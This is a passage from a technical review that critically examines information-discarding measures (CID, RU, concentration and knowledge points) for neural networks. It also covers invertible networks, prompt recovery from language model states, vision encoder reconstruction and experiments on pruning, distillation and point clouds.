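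To check the effect of the decoder, they repeated the measurement with eight blocks and reported that the maps did not change significantly, though they compared the maps only visually and gave no numbers. The test is also weak because the two decoders have the same design and training objective, so they probably share most of their weaknesses.

Changing the type of decoder can matter much more. *Lost in Embeddings* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) trained three decoders on the same features from LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. On photographs taken by blind people, the average error was 0.050 for a three-layer network with 27 million parameters, 0.064 for a five-layer network with 39 million, and 0.237 for a transformer with 40 million. If these are mean squared errors, the best and worst decoders would differ by 0.78 nats on RU's scale. The smallest decoder had the lowest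 error, so adding parameters does not guarantee a stronger decoder.

The first studies of feature inversion took two approaches. In 2015, Mahendran and Vedaldi searched for an image whose features matched a given set, with a penalty for unnatural images. In 2016, Dosovitskiy and Brox instead trained a network to predict the image directly from its features, as RU does.

A decoder trained on squared error tends to blur details that it can't determine from the layer. In the 2019 version of their work, Ma and colleagues found that edges were usually better reconstructed than textures and colours. This may reflect the network, but the training objective could produce the same pattern. Suppose a feature records the presence of fine black and white stripes but not which stripes are black. The decoder then minimises its expected error by outputting plain grey, with a squared error of 0.25 at every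 pixel. A decoder with a strong image prior, meaning built-in information about what images look like, might draw sharp stripes instead. It would put them in the wrong positions half the time, for an average squared error of 0.5, so RU would be worse for the more informative picture. For other details, a prior could lower RU by filling in what the layer dropped, such as the usual wing colour of a recognisable bird.

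Running the reconstruction through the layer again can help distinguish a weak decoder from a real loss of information. If the reconstruction differs from the original image but produces the same feature, the layer can't distinguish the two images. If it produces a different feature, the decoder has missed information that the original feature contained. Słowikowski and Majewski use a similar check when recovering text from GPT-2. They run each recovered token back through the model, and the accumulated mismatch differs by about ten orders of magnitude between correct and incorrect texts. Even when their search chose the wrong token, the right one was usually near the top of the candidate list, so most of the errors came from the search. Ma and colleagues do not report such a check for RU.

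### Networks that lose nothing

Some networks are designed to be exactly invertible. A common building block splits the activations into two halves, a and b, and outputs b and a + F(b), where F can be any function. To undo the step, one computes F(b) from the first output and subtracts it from the second. For example, if a = 0.3, b = 0.8 and F squares its input, the outputs are 0.8 and 0.94, and 0.94 − 0.64 gives back 0.3. *i-RevNet* (2018) uses these blocks and reduces image resolution by rearranging values instead of deleting them. *m-RevNet* (2021) compares such architectures and describes a related design, i-ResNet, which limits how strongly each layer can stretch its input and finds the inverse by repeated approximation.

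According to *PIE* (2021), i-RevNet shows that a network can generalise well on complicated problems without losing information. The network is invertible up to its last layer, so it discards nothing until it reduces the image to a class prediction at the end. CID nevertheless gives some pixels higher discarding scores than others.

Ma and colleagues again defend CID as a measure of numerical contribution. They argue that invertible networks usually shrink the activations from unimportant pixels and boost those from important ones, but they give no measurements to support this. If they are right, CID detects something real in such networks, but "emphasis" would be a better name for it than "information discarding".

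RU looks like the right measure for these networks, and Ma and colleagues point out that the network's own inverse could serve as the decoder. But an exact inverse returns the noisy copy it was given, so x̂′ = x′. The reconstruction then differs from x by exactly the added noise, the expected squared deviation is σᵢ², and

RUᵢ = log σᵢ + ½ log(2πe),

which is the formula for CID. The optimiser also faces the same problem as before, so every pixel gets the same score under both measures. With a perfect decoder, then, RU inherits CID's sensitivity to the scale of individual hidden units. Halving one of two copied pixels, for example, raises its RU by the same 0.46 nats as its CID, although the decoder recovers both pixels exactly.

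This happens because Ma and colleagues train the decoder to reproduce the noisy copy but measure its error against the clean photograph, so even a perfect reproduction of the noisy copy counts as an error. Measuring the error against the noisy copy would fix this. An exact inverse would then have no error, and RU would be minus infinity for every pixel, as it should be for a network that loses no information.

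### Recovering prompts from language models

Nikolaou and colleagues proved the uniqueness of language model states, but that alone does not make it practical to recover a prompt. If each pixel had 256 grey levels and the sum layer's weights differed from 1 by tiny random amounts, the layer would almost surely give every photograph its own output too. But its CID and RU would hardly change, and its one output number would have to be stored with at least 8,192 bits to identify every possible photograph.

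Language model states can hold far more information, and Nikolaou and colleagues show that recovering the exact input from them is practical. The state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that point, so their algorithm, SipIt, can recover the prompt one token at a time. It tries candidates for the first token until one reproduces the first state, then does the same for the second, keeping the first token fixed. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a 20-token prompt takes at most 640,000 trials, even though there are about 10⁹⁰ possible prompts. SipIt uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first.

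On GPT-2 Small, SipIt recovered all 100 test prompts of 20 tokens, including ten made of random tokens, in an average of 28 seconds. Trying candidate tokens in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds. An earlier gradient method recovered none of the prompts.

SipIt needs the state at every position. The theorem implies that the final state alone identifies the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave finding an efficient way to recover it to future work. When the states at every position are available, each has to identify only one token out of 32,000, or about 15 bits, whereas the final state alone would have to identify all 20 tokens, or about 300 bits.

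The proof also assumes exact arithmetic, but in practice states are rounded, so the distance between them matters. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) proves that a set of states stays distinct if each state moves by less than half the smallest distance between any two. In Nikolaou and colleagues' sample, the closest pair of last-layer states in Llama-3.1-8B was 0.620 apart. Each state has 4,096 numbers, so rounding them in steps smaller than 0.620/√4,096, or about 0.01, can't merge any pair in that sample.

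Von Strauss tested Llama and Qwen models with 0.5 billion to 8 billion parameters on text from film reviews and web pages. No two prompts shared a state at full precision or when the activations were rounded to 8 bits. When they were rounded to 4 bits, 1,713 pairs of prompts shared a state in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers. Nikolaou and colleagues found no shared states in 4-bit models, but they had rounded the weights instead of the activations. Rounding the weights changes the function the model computes but doesn't limit each activation to 16 levels.

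Von Strauss found that, in the hardest cases, the states moved less per changed token when prompts were longer. He did not test whether this makes recovery harder.

*Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) distinguishes invertibility on any input from invertibility on a restricted set of inputs. A search over arbitrary inputs can find one that produces roughly the right output but doesn't resemble the original. Language models are invertible only on a restricted set of inputs, and SipIt benefits from this by considering only real tokens.

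### Rebuilding images from vision encoders

Vision encoders turn images into features for other models. *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis* (2025) compares encoders that differ in resolution, training objective and feature size by rebuilding images from their hidden features.

*From Preimage Search To Source-Grounded Feature Inversion* (2026) scores reconstructions by their cosine similarity to the original pixels, where 1 is a perfect match up to overall scale. The reconstructions scored 0.94 for ResNet18, a convolutional network, and 0.71 for ViT-B/32, a vision transformer. Rounding ResNet18's features to 8 bits, or adding Gaussian noise of up to 0.1 relative to the features, made almost no difference. Deleting half the channels of ViT-B/32's features reduced its score to 0.30, so the reconstruction depended on combining information from many channels.

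The same experiments show that a decoder fitted to one network may not work on another. Inverse maps fitted to two trained copies of ResNet18 scored 0.94 and 0.88 on their own copy, but 0.02 and −0.08 when swapped. The copies had the same architecture, so the low scores reflect a mismatch between decoder and network, not a loss of information. RU also needs a new decoder for every network, so some of the difference between two networks' scores may come from how well each decoder was trained.

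*Readout Representation* (2025) tests how far a feature can move before the image can no longer be recovered from it. It perturbs features from VGG19, a convolutional network, and rebuilds the images with a deep image prior, an untrained network whose structure favours natural-looking images. Reconstructions from early and middle layers stayed faithful even after substantial perturbations. RU's tolerance, set by input noise of about three grey levels, therefore covers only a small part of the range of features from which a good decoder can recover the image.

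Li and colleagues measured what information is lost between a vision encoder and a language model. Many models that accept images pass the encoder's output through a connector, a small network that converts it into a form the language model can use. LLaVA's connector keeps all 576 image patches, Idefics2's compresses its patches into 64 vectors, and Qwen2.5-VL's merges every four patches into one. For each model, Li and colleagues trained a decoder to rebuild the encoder's patch features from the connector's output.

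The average errors on a standard set of photographs were 0.087 for LLaVA, 0.796 for Idefics2 and 1.069 for Qwen2.5-VL. Li and colleagues standardised the features before training, so if the errors are averages per number, as their size suggests, a decoder that always guessed the mean would score about 1. The Qwen2.5-VL decoder therefore seems to have recovered nothing. This is hard to attribute to the connector, which passes on 70 percent as many numbers as it receives, because Idefics2 had a lower error with a connector that passes on only 40 percent. LLaVA also had a simple decoder, while the other two had transformers, which did worst when decoders were compared on LLaVA's features. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the connector lost the information or the decoder failed to recover it.

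Their second measure needs no decoder. For each image, they find the most similar images before and after the connector and count how many appear in both lists. The overlap was around 50 percent for LLaVA and Idefics2 but about 10 percent for Qwen2.5-VL. Yet Qwen2.5-VL's features worked better after the connector for finding photographs of the same bird species. The share of searches with a correct match among the top five rose from 11.7 to 26.4 percent, while LLaVA's fell from 21.8 to 17.2 percent. A low overlap shows that the connector has rearranged the features, which can make them more useful.

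Comparing images within one model is safer, because the decoder stays the same. Images with higher reconstruction errors tended to get worse captions in LLaVA and Idefics2, but the rank correlations were weak (−0.08 and −0.21), and the correlation for Qwen2.5-VL was zero. Cluttered images could also be harder both to rebuild and to describe, which would produce such a correlation even if the connector lost nothing important.

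A test on questions about photographs helps separate these explanations for LLaVA. The test needs labels, which are masks that people drew around the part of each image that contains the answer. LLaVA was less accurate when the error was high inside the mask and more accurate when it was high outside. Clutter alone would probably reduce accuracy in both cases, so this result supports the view that LLaVA's connector sometimes loses details the model needs. Idefics2 was less accurate when the error was high in either region, so clutter remains a possible explanation for that model.

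## Comparing layers and networks with these scores: experiments and checks

Ma and colleagues used CID and RU to compare networks of different depths, pruned networks and networks trained in different ways. They mostly used AlexNet, VGG and ResNet, image networks published between 2012 and 2016, with small photographs in ten classes from CIFAR-10 and photographs of 200 bird species from CUB200-2011. In most experiments they cropped each photograph to the object's bounding box, a hand-drawn rectangle around it, so the label-free scores still relied on annotation at that stage.

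### Depth and narrow layers

Deeper networks usually had higher CID and RU than shallower ones, and Ma and colleagues conclude that they discard more input information. The higher RU means that the decoder rebuilt the photographs less accurately for deeper networks. The solution for linear layers suggests that the higher CID means only that the pixels influenced the feature less equally in those networks.

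Ma and colleagues also converted three ResNets into autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input, and found CID curves similar to those of the classifiers. The similarity is odd if CID measures what a layer drops because the task doesn't need it, since an autoencoder has to reproduce every pixel. Much of the curve may instead come from the architecture, for example from how convolutions spread each pixel's influence. Untrained networks with the same architecture would be a good test, but the paper gives no such baseline for its depth comparison.

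Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, did compare trained and random weights, using a different measure. In nine networks trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, they sampled small patches of the input to each convolutional layer and used a linear decoder to reconstruct each patch from the layer's output. Their score, R², is the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers. In seven of the nine networks, including AlexNet, VGG16 and ResNet50, the decoder recovered nearly all the variance at the first layer whose filters cover more than one position, but only 10 to 40 percent at the last such layer.

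The degree to which a layer compresses its input predicted recoverability more consistently than depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues measured compression by counting the directions that explain 98 percent of the variance in a layer's input patches and dividing by the number of output channels. The rank correlation between this ratio and recoverability ranged from −0.55 to −0.91 across networks. Depth had no significant correlation with recoverability in ResNet50 or MobileNetV2, where wide and narrow layers alternate. Training did not consistently raise or lower recoverability across architectures, compared with random weights.

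These scores start over at each layer, so they don't measure how much of the original photograph is left. They therefore can't confirm or refute the CID result, but they are a reason to check layer widths before attributing a rise in CID to depth.

Ma and colleagues tested how narrow layers affect CID. In 2019 they inserted a block into ResNets that squeezed the feature through eight channels and had no skip connection, the path that normally carries a block's input past it unchanged. The networks with this block usually had higher CID, with a marked jump at the block itself. In 2022 they reduced one late convolutional layer of VGG-16 and VGG-19 to four output channels and trained the networks to tell birds from random ImageNet pictures. CID again jumped at the altered layer.

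This is some of the better evidence for CID, because a narrow layer doesn't necessarily affect the score. For example, the sum layer reduces a photograph to a single number and still gets the lowest CID possible for a linear layer.

### Pruning, distillation and adversarial training

Pruning removes weights from a trained network to make it smaller. Ma and colleagues took a VGG-16 trained on the birds and pruned it to several sizes. CID fell, while RU and concentration showed no clear change. Ma and colleagues infer that pruned networks are worse at removing redundant pixels but keep enough information to rebuild the input.

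CID changed little. At the last fully connected layer, it fell by 0.003 with 38 percent of the parameters left, by 0.005 with 12.8 percent and by 0.033 with 8 percent. If these are nats per pixel, as in several of the paper's charts, the noise a typical pixel could carry shrank by 0.3, 0.5 and 3.2 percent. Ma and colleagues don't report how much CID varies between training runs, so the first two changes could be due to chance. They do report that removing 93.3 percent of the parameters did not significantly change the maps of pixel-wise CID.

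In knowledge distillation, a student network learns to imitate a teacher. Ma and colleagues trained AlexNet students on the bird images, using VGG-16, ResNet-18 or ResNet-34 as the teacher. The students had lower CID than an AlexNet trained without distillation, which Ma and colleagues take to mean that distillation helps a network preserve information. They add that distillation may make features more sensitive to noise, because the students learned mainly from their teachers and used less of the noisy information in real training data.

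Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network, had the opposite effect. In the one pair of networks compared, the AlexNet trained this way on the birds had higher CID and higher concentration than the ordinary one. The attack took ten steps of 0.001, so it could change a pixel by at most 0.01. If both figures use the same pixel scale, this is close to the noise of 0.012 that sets the tolerance for CID, so the network was trained on changes of about the size that CID measures.

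Ma and colleagues describe the lower CID after distillation as preserved information and the higher CID after adversarial training as removed noise. Both descriptions may be right, but CID doesn't distinguish useful from useless information, so a change in CID alone can't show whether a network has improved.

### Robustness

Ma and colleagues argue that a network with high CID has discarded noise and should therefore be more robust. To test this, they attacked the original and pruned VGG-16 networks. For each photograph, they took the 20 wrong species that the network ranked as most likely. For each of these species, they increased an adversarial change to the photograph until the network's prediction just switched to that species. They measured robustness as the average size of these changes.

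| Parameters kept | Change in CID | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 0.00276 |
| 38.0% | −0.003 | 0.00281 |
| 12.8% | −0.005 | 0.00254 |
| 8.0% | −0.033 | 0.00109 |

The paper concludes that higher CID usually means higher robustness. However, the network that keeps 38 percent of the original's parameters has lower CID than the original and is slightly more robust. With four networks, a random ordering would match the claim at least this well one time in six. Most of the apparent relationship comes from the smallest network, and removing 92 percent of a network's parameters could make it fragile for many reasons unrelated to CID.

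There is also a theoretical reason to doubt the link. CID divides out a feature's overall sensitivity, which matters a great deal for robustness. If a linear layer reacts twice as strongly to every change in a photograph, while its feature for the unchanged photograph stays the same, an attacker needs a change only half as large for the same effect, but CID stays the same.

### Concentration

Concentration compares how much a layer discards from the background and from the object. It is the average CID of background pixels minus the average CID of object pixels:

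concentration = (1/n_bg) Σ_bg Hᵢ − (1/n_fg) Σ_fg Hᵢ,

where n_bg and n_fg are the numbers of background and object pixels. A high value means that background pixels tolerate more noise. Unlike CID, concentration always needs a label, in the form of a mask or bounding box for the object. Ma and colleagues accept that it doesn't suit tasks that depend on the background.

For a linear layer, the tolerance and the normaliser cancel out, so concentration is the logarithm of the ratio of the geometric mean gradient norm of object pixels to that of background pixels. A concentration of 0.69 nats means that object pixels have twice the influence of background pixels. Concentration still depends on the scale of individual hidden units. If one hidden unit copies an object pixel and another copies a background pixel, halving the first unit's output lowers concentration by 0.69 nats, even if the next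 layer compensates exactly.

Ma and colleagues plotted concentration against accuracy and found that more accurate networks usually had higher concentration, though they give no correlation coefficient. On the bird images, VGG networks used more of the background than AlexNet did in early layers and focused more on the bird in late layers. The curves changed sharply at the last few layers. Ma and colleagues attribute this to fully connected layers quickly discarding irrelevant information.

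These measurements used photographs cropped to 1.5 times the width and height of the bird's bounding box. If the crops were centred on the bird, some of the concentration there could arise without the network recognising it, because pixels near the edge of an image usually influence fewer hidden units in a convolutional network. Moving the birds off-centre would test this.

The damaged VGG networks are a further complication because their concentration rose slightly. Ma and colleagues suggest that a layer with only four channels encodes fewer but more discriminative features and drops the background earlier. The explanation is plausible, but it means concentration can rise when someone deliberately makes a network worse.

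### The claimed proof

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why concentration should go with good performance. They define the efficiency of a feature as

ρ = I(F;Y) / I(X;F),

where Y is the class label. This is the information the feature has about the class for each unit of information it has about the input. Their derivation ends with

ρ = C₁ + (C₂ × concentration − C₃) / (2(C₄ − CID)),

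where the four Cs are constants and C₂ is positive. Among networks with similar CID, higher concentration would then mean higher efficiency. Their conference slides leave out the condition about similar CID and present the positive correlation as "theoretically proved".

The derivation starts from two correct identities. Because the input determines the feature, I(F;Y) = I(X;Y) − I(X;Y|F), where the last term is the label information that the feature lacks. The denominator is I(X;F) = H(X) − H(X|F). Ma and colleagues then assume that the missing label information is a fixed share of the uncertainty that remains about each part of the photograph:

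I(X;Y|F) = γ_fg H(X_fg|F) + γ_bg H(X_bg|F).

They argue that the object's share, γ_fg, is larger than the background's, γ_bg, because the label depends mainly on the object. C₂ is the difference between the two.

The most serious problem is that they replace H(X|F) with CID. H(X|F) is the uncertainty about the input averaged over all photographs and features, whereas CID is the entropy of small noise around one photograph. Ma and colleagues drew this distinction themselves in 2019, in a table where they describe I(F;X) as covering all samples and their measure as covering a small range of features for a single sample.

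The toy layers show how large the error can be. Suppose the 1,024 pixels are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, so H(X) is 0. The sum layer and a layer that copies the photograph both have a total CID of about −3,055 nats, so H(X) − CID is about 4,400 bits for each. For the copying layer, this is roughly the information that survives noise at the chosen tolerance. For the sum layer, the same noise changes the sum of the pixels by about 0.39, so only about 4.6 bits survive. H(X) − CID therefore overstates the sum layer's information almost a thousandfold.

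The argument still fails if we keep the exact quantities. Under the conditions of Amjad and Geiger's theorem, I(X;F) is infinite, while I(F;Y) can't exceed the entropy of the label, which is 7.6 bits for 200 equally common species. So efficiency is zero for every layer, whatever its concentration.

A second mismatch is easier to fix. The algebra treats concentration as the background's total entropy minus the object's total entropy, but the definition uses averages. Suppose a 900-pixel crop is 1.5 times the size of the bounding box in each direction, so the box covers 400 pixels. If the average CID is −3.0 inside the box and −2.6 outside, concentration is 0.4 using averages. The totals are −1,200 for the object and −1,300 for the background, which gives −100, so the two versions can have opposite signs.

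With averages, the coefficient of concentration in the numerator of ρ becomes (γ_fg − γ_bg) n_fg n_bg / n, where n is the total number of pixels. This is still positive if γ_fg > γ_bg. The coefficient depends on the size of the object, but cropping every photograph to the same proportions keeps it constant, so the error matters little in that setting.

The shares are a bigger problem because they vary between networks, so they can't be treated as constants. If a feature contains all the information the photograph has about the class, no label information is missing and both shares are zero. C₂ is then zero too, and concentration no longer appears in the formula. By this derivation, concentration doesn't affect the efficiency of the features a good classifier should produce. The plotted networks are therefore the only evidence for a link between concentration and accuracy.

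### Finding objects and removing pixels

Two further experiments test whether CID identifies important pixels. In the first, Ma and colleagues trained VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on uncropped bird photographs and measured how much of each bounding box received high importance, meaning low CID. CID scored 0.578 on VGG-16, against 0.507 for Grad-CAM and 0.489 for LRP. On ResNet-50 it scored 0.493, against 0.355 for Grad-CAM and 0.367 for CAM, an older method that weights the last convolutional layer's channels by their contribution to the class.

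CID clearly did better at finding birds, although Ma and colleagues say they didn't design it for this. The test scores how well a map locates the bird, which may differ from what the network uses. If a network recognised gulls by the sea behind them, an accurate map would highlight the sea and score badly. The comparison also omits the most informative baseline, the gradient norm of each pixel at the same layer, which ranks pixels exactly as CID does when the layer is linear.

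The second experiment removed pixels from the bird photographs, starting with those that each method rated least important, and measured how quickly AlexNet's accuracy fell. It fell more slowly with CID than with LRP or three gradient-based methods. This result is useful because CID measures tolerance to very small noise, which might not have predicted the effect of removing pixels altogether. But Ma and colleagues objected to earlier deletion methods because the replacement value may carry meaning for the network, and that objection applies to this test too.

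### Point clouds

In *Verifiability and Predictability*, Shen, Wei and colleagues (2021) extended CID to networks that classify three-dimensional objects from point clouds, which are sets of points on an object's surface. They treated each point as an input unit and added noise to its coordinates. Moving a point can change which neighbours a network groups it with, so they kept the original groups fixed while adding noise.

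They also capped the noise at a standard deviation of 0.08. Many of these networks keep only the largest activation in each group of points, so some points have no effect and could carry infinite noise. The cap keeps the totals finite, but its value affects them. Doubling the cap would add at most 0.69 nats for each coordinate at the cap and nothing for the rest, which could change the order of the networks.

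Most point-cloud datasets contain no background, so Shen and colleagues added one to measure concentration. For each object, they sampled 500 points from objects of other classes, matched their density to the object's and placed them randomly around it. The table gives their results for seven networks on ModelNet40, a dataset of everyday objects, measured at a fully connected layer near the output.

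| Network | Total CID | Concentration | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSCNN | −8,010 | 2.220 | 2.314 |
| PointNet++ | −8,166 | 1.625 | 2.504 |
| Point2Sequence | −8,328 | 1.321 | 2.526 |
| PointNet | −8,370 | 1.089 | 1.994 |
| PointSIFT | −8,416 | 0.079 | 2.839 |
| PointConv | −8,766 | 0.865 | 2.878 |
| DGCNN | −9,188 | 1.336 | 2.421 |

These figures don't support the claim that high CID makes a network more robust. The two most robust networks, PointConv and PointSIFT, are among the three with the lowest CID, and the rank correlation between CID and robustness across all seven networks is −0.36. Seven different architectures are too few to establish that high CID makes a network less robust.

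The evidence on concentration is a little more favourable. Shen and colleagues report comparable accuracies for four of these networks: 92.5 percent for RSCNN, 90.8 for Point2Sequence, 89.6 for PointNet++ and 89.0 for PointConv. Ranking them by concentration gives the same order, except that Point2Sequence and PointNet++ swap places. A random ordering would again match the accuracy ranking at least this closely one time in six.

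Shen and colleagues derived two more measures from CID. Neighbourhood inconsistency is the gap between the highest and lowest CID among a point's 16 nearest neighbours, averaged over all points. Rotation non-robustness measures how much the pattern of noise changes when the object turns, so a low value means the network relies on similar points in every orientation.

Researchers used these measures and adversarial robustness to test four hypotheses about network components. For example, they expected a component that reweights features by local coordinates to improve rotation robustness, and one that combines features at several scales to improve adversarial robustness and neighbourhood consistency. They compared networks with and without each component on three datasets and counted any improvement as verification. The results matched the hypotheses in 18 of 21 comparisons, and in 33 of 39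 when they added the components to other networks.

The results are too weak to verify some of the four hypotheses, although Shen and colleagues call all four verified. Removing the orientation component from PointSIFT raised its rotation non-robustness from 3.9 to 7.3 on ModelNet40 but lowered it from 6.3 to 5.6 on 3D MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Using four scales instead of three changed Point2Sequence's adversarial robustness by only 0.005, 0.006 and −0.011 on the three datasets, which is weak evidence without repeated training runs.

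Better scores also didn't always come with higher accuracy. Adding the local-coordinates component to Point2Sequence lowered its rotation non-robustness on 3D MNIST from 6.9 to 4.4, but its accuracy fell from 87.1 to 77.3 percent. The same component lowered accuracy in all nine tests on PointNet++, Point2Sequence and RSCNN. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that rotation robustness can require a network to give up orientation-dependent features that help it tell objects apart.

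### Replications and transformers

No independent group appears to have replicated the CID experiments, and no one appears to have published work applying CID to transformers. The evidence comes mostly from the group that introduced the measure and from older image networks. Quanshi Zhang, a co-author of Ma and colleagues' work, supervised the point-cloud study. The papers by Cheng and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, which use the score to count knowledge points, belong to the same line of research.

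The closest work on transformers, *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025), instead measures how well information about the input can be recovered. It studies three sizes of vision transformer, a network that divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. At every layer, linear decoders reconstruct the patches' original embeddings. One decoder receives only a patch's own token, while the other receives the tokens of all patches. If the second does much better, information about the patch has moved to other tokens, and a measure based only on the patch's own token would wrongly count it as lost. CID would avoid this mistake if it used the whole layer as the feature.

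The same study gives another reason not to treat depth as decisive. All three models went through the same broad phases from layer to layer, but the medium-sized ViT-B ended with a better geometric arrangement of the classes than the much deeper ViT-L (scores of 1.68 and 4.17, where lower is better).

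## Counting the image regions a network uses

Cheng and colleagues used CID to count the image regions that a layer uses much more than it uses the background, and Zhang and colleagues extended the method to text and point clouds. Both papers use the counts to explain why a network that imitates another network often performs better than one that learns from labels alone.

### From scores to counts

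The method starts with one CID value Hᵢ for each cell of a 16-by-16 grid over the photograph. H̄ is the average over the cells that show background. A cell is a knowledge point if its score is lower than this average by more than a threshold b:

H̄ − Hᵢ > b.

Zhang and colleagues set b to 0.2 nats for most image networks and 0.25 for AlexNet. CID is the logarithm of the noise level σ plus a constant, so H̄ corresponds to the geometric mean of σ over the background. With b = 0.2, a cell is a knowledge point if its σ is less than e^−0.2, or about 82 percent, of that mean. For AlexNet, the limit is 78 percent. In a linear layer, a cell passes the 0.2 threshold if it influences the feature at least 22 percent more than a typical background cell does.

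Background cells can also be knowledge points, if they score well below their own average. The foreground ratio λ is the share of knowledge points that lie on the object, averaged over photographs:

λ = average of N_fg / (N_fg + N_bg),

where N_fg and N_bg are the numbers of knowledge points on the object and in the background. Both the threshold and λ require someone to have marked where the object is.

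The table shows made-up scores, in nats, for a photograph of a bird on a grid of 3 by 3 cells.

| Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|
| −2.4 | −2.5 | −2.4 |
| −3.0 (bird) | −3.1 (bird) | −2.4 |
| −2.9 (bird) | −2.6 (bird) | −2.8 |

The five background cells average −2.5, so a cell must score below −2.7 to count as a knowledge point. Three bird cells and one background cell qualify, so λ is 3/4 = 0.75. Suppose another network gives the bird cells the same scores but every background cell a score 0.25 lower. The limit falls to −2.95 and only two bird cells qualify, although the bird can carry as much noise as before.

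The count therefore measures contrast with the background, not the amount of information in a layer. A layer that copies the whole photograph has no knowledge points, because every cell gets the same score. If a layer copies everything except one background cell, the background average is infinite in theory, so the other 255 cells all count as knowledge points.

λ also needs a reference point, because a network that scored cells at random would get a λ equal to the object's share of the grid. In one of the datasets, Zhang and colleagues cropped photographs to 1.5 times the width and height of the object's bounding box and counted the whole box as object. The box fills 44 percent of such a crop, so a λ of 0.44 there would mean no preference for the object.

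### Three hypotheses about distillation

*A Controlled Study of Feature-Based Knowledge Distillation Across Student Designs* (2026) describes the original form of knowledge distillation, from Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues, in which a student network learns from the correct labels and from its teacher's probabilities for every class. A teacher might rate a photograph as 80 percent husky and 15 percent wolf, which gives the student more information than the label "husky". Later methods also train the student to imitate the teacher's features.

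Cheng and colleagues first choose a layer and train the student up to that layer using only the teacher's features, minimising ‖f_T(x) − f_S(x)‖², the squared distance between the teacher's and student's features. They then freeze these layers and train the rest on class labels. A baseline network with the same architecture learns from labels throughout.

Their first hypothesis is that the student ends up with more knowledge points on the object and fewer in the background than the baseline does. They reason that a good teacher has this pattern and that the student copies it.

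The second hypothesis is that a student learns its knowledge points simultaneously, whereas a baseline learns them one after another. To test it, Cheng and colleagues find the epoch (one pass through the training data) at which each photograph has the most knowledge points on the object. They then add up how far the network's weights have moved by that epoch m̂:

weight distance = Σ ‖w_k − w_{k−1}‖ / ‖w₀‖, for k = 1 to m̂,

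where w_k are the weights after epoch k and w₀ the initial ones. D_mean is the average of this distance over photographs and D_var is its variance. If two photographs peak at distances of 0.4 and 0.6, D_mean is 0.5 and D_var is 0.01. The hypothesis predicts that both are lower for the student.

A low D_mean shows that the count peaked after the weights had moved little, and a low D_var shows that it peaked at similar points for different photographs. Neither measure records the order in which a network learns the parts of a single photograph. For example, a network that learned heads in the first epoch, wings in the second and tails in the third, for every bird, would have a D_var of zero even though it learned the parts in sequence.

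The third hypothesis is that students learn with fewer "detours", meaning knowledge points that a network picks up and later drops. The stability measure is

ρ = |S_M| / |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ S_M|,

where S_j is the set of knowledge points on the object after epoch j, and M is the last epoch. (This ρ is unrelated to the efficiency that Ma and colleagues write with the same letter.) If the three bird cells in the example are the final knowledge points and the fourth bird cell had qualified in an earlier epoch, ρ is 3/4.

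### Results for image networks

In their main experiments, Zhang and colleagues used AlexNet, three VGG networks and three ResNets on photographs from CUB200-2011 (birds), ILSVRC-2013 DET (land mammals) and Pascal VOC 2012 (everyday objects). At the first fully connected layer of VGG-16, on the bird images, the student averaged 43.77 knowledge points on the object and the baseline averaged 22.50. The student had fewer in the background (8.73 against 11.27), so its λ was higher (0.84 against 0.68).

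The results include 57 comparisons between a student and a baseline across all the networks, layers and datasets. The table shows how many agree with the hypotheses.

| Measure | Prediction for the student | As predicted | Equal | Opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object knowledge points | more | 51 | 0 | 6 |
| Background knowledge points | fewer | 33 | 0 | 24 |
| λ | higher | 42 | 6 | 9 |
| D_mean | lower | 46 | 0 | 11 |
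| D_var | lower | 48 | 0 | 9 |
| ρ | higher | 35 | 5 | 17 |

The evidence that the student has more knowledge points on the object than the baseline is strong for AlexNet and VGG, where 35 of 36 comparisons support this. It is weaker for ResNets. On the bird images, the ResNet-152 student had fewer than the baseline at all three layers tested. At the first fully connected layer, it had 44.81 against 45.62, a gap so small that it may be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues report what appears to be the same VGG-11 student twice, with 34.06 knowledge points in one table and 30.69 in another, so differences of two or three points mean little without repeated training runs.

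The prediction about the background mostly fails on Pascal VOC, where the student had more background knowledge points in 14 of 18 comparisons. Zhang and colleagues describe such cases as "very few" and attribute them to the teachers' earlier training on ImageNet, which taught the teachers more than the task needed. λ is still often higher, because the object count rose by more. *On Explaining Knowledge Distillation* (2024) supports this part of the hypothesis with a different method, which maps the features that students take from their teachers. These features were mainly on the object, while those students left out were in the background or on less relevant parts.

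For learning speed, Zhang and colleagues again report only a few failures and attribute them to the shallow architectures of AlexNet and VGG-11. However, nine of the 11 failures for D_mean come from ResNets, the deepest networks in the study. In the ResNet-50 student at the last layer, the weights moved 927 times their initial length before the count peaked, compared with 111 times for the baseline.

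The evidence on detours is the weakest of the three. The student may have a higher ρ without having dropped fewer knowledge points. For VGG-16 on birds at the first fully connected layer, ρ was 0.66 for the student and 0.50 for the baseline. Dividing the final counts by these values suggests that the student tried about 66 knowledge points during training and the baseline about 45, so each dropped about 22. These figures are approximate because ρ is an average over photographs. At the second layer, the student again had the higher ρ but dropped about 31 points, compared with 23 for the baseline. Its ρ was higher because it kept more points, which the first hypothesis already covers.

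Zhang and colleagues also plot λ against accuracy for one student at different epochs of its training, and find that the two rise together. Many properties of a network change as it trains, so this correlation doesn't show that a high λ causes high accuracy or that λ could predict which of two fully trained networks is more accurate.

### Teachers with more training data

In these comparisons, the teachers had trained on ImageNet before learning the task, while the baselines started from scratch. A student could therefore benefit, through its teacher, from photographs that its baseline never trained on, even if imitation has no advantage of its own.

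In a smaller experiment, Zhang and colleagues also trained VGG-16 teachers from scratch. The table compares the average numbers of object knowledge points.

| Images and layer | Teacher from scratch | Its student | Baseline | Student of a pretrained teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, first layer | 34.00 | 29.57 | 22.50 | 43.77 |
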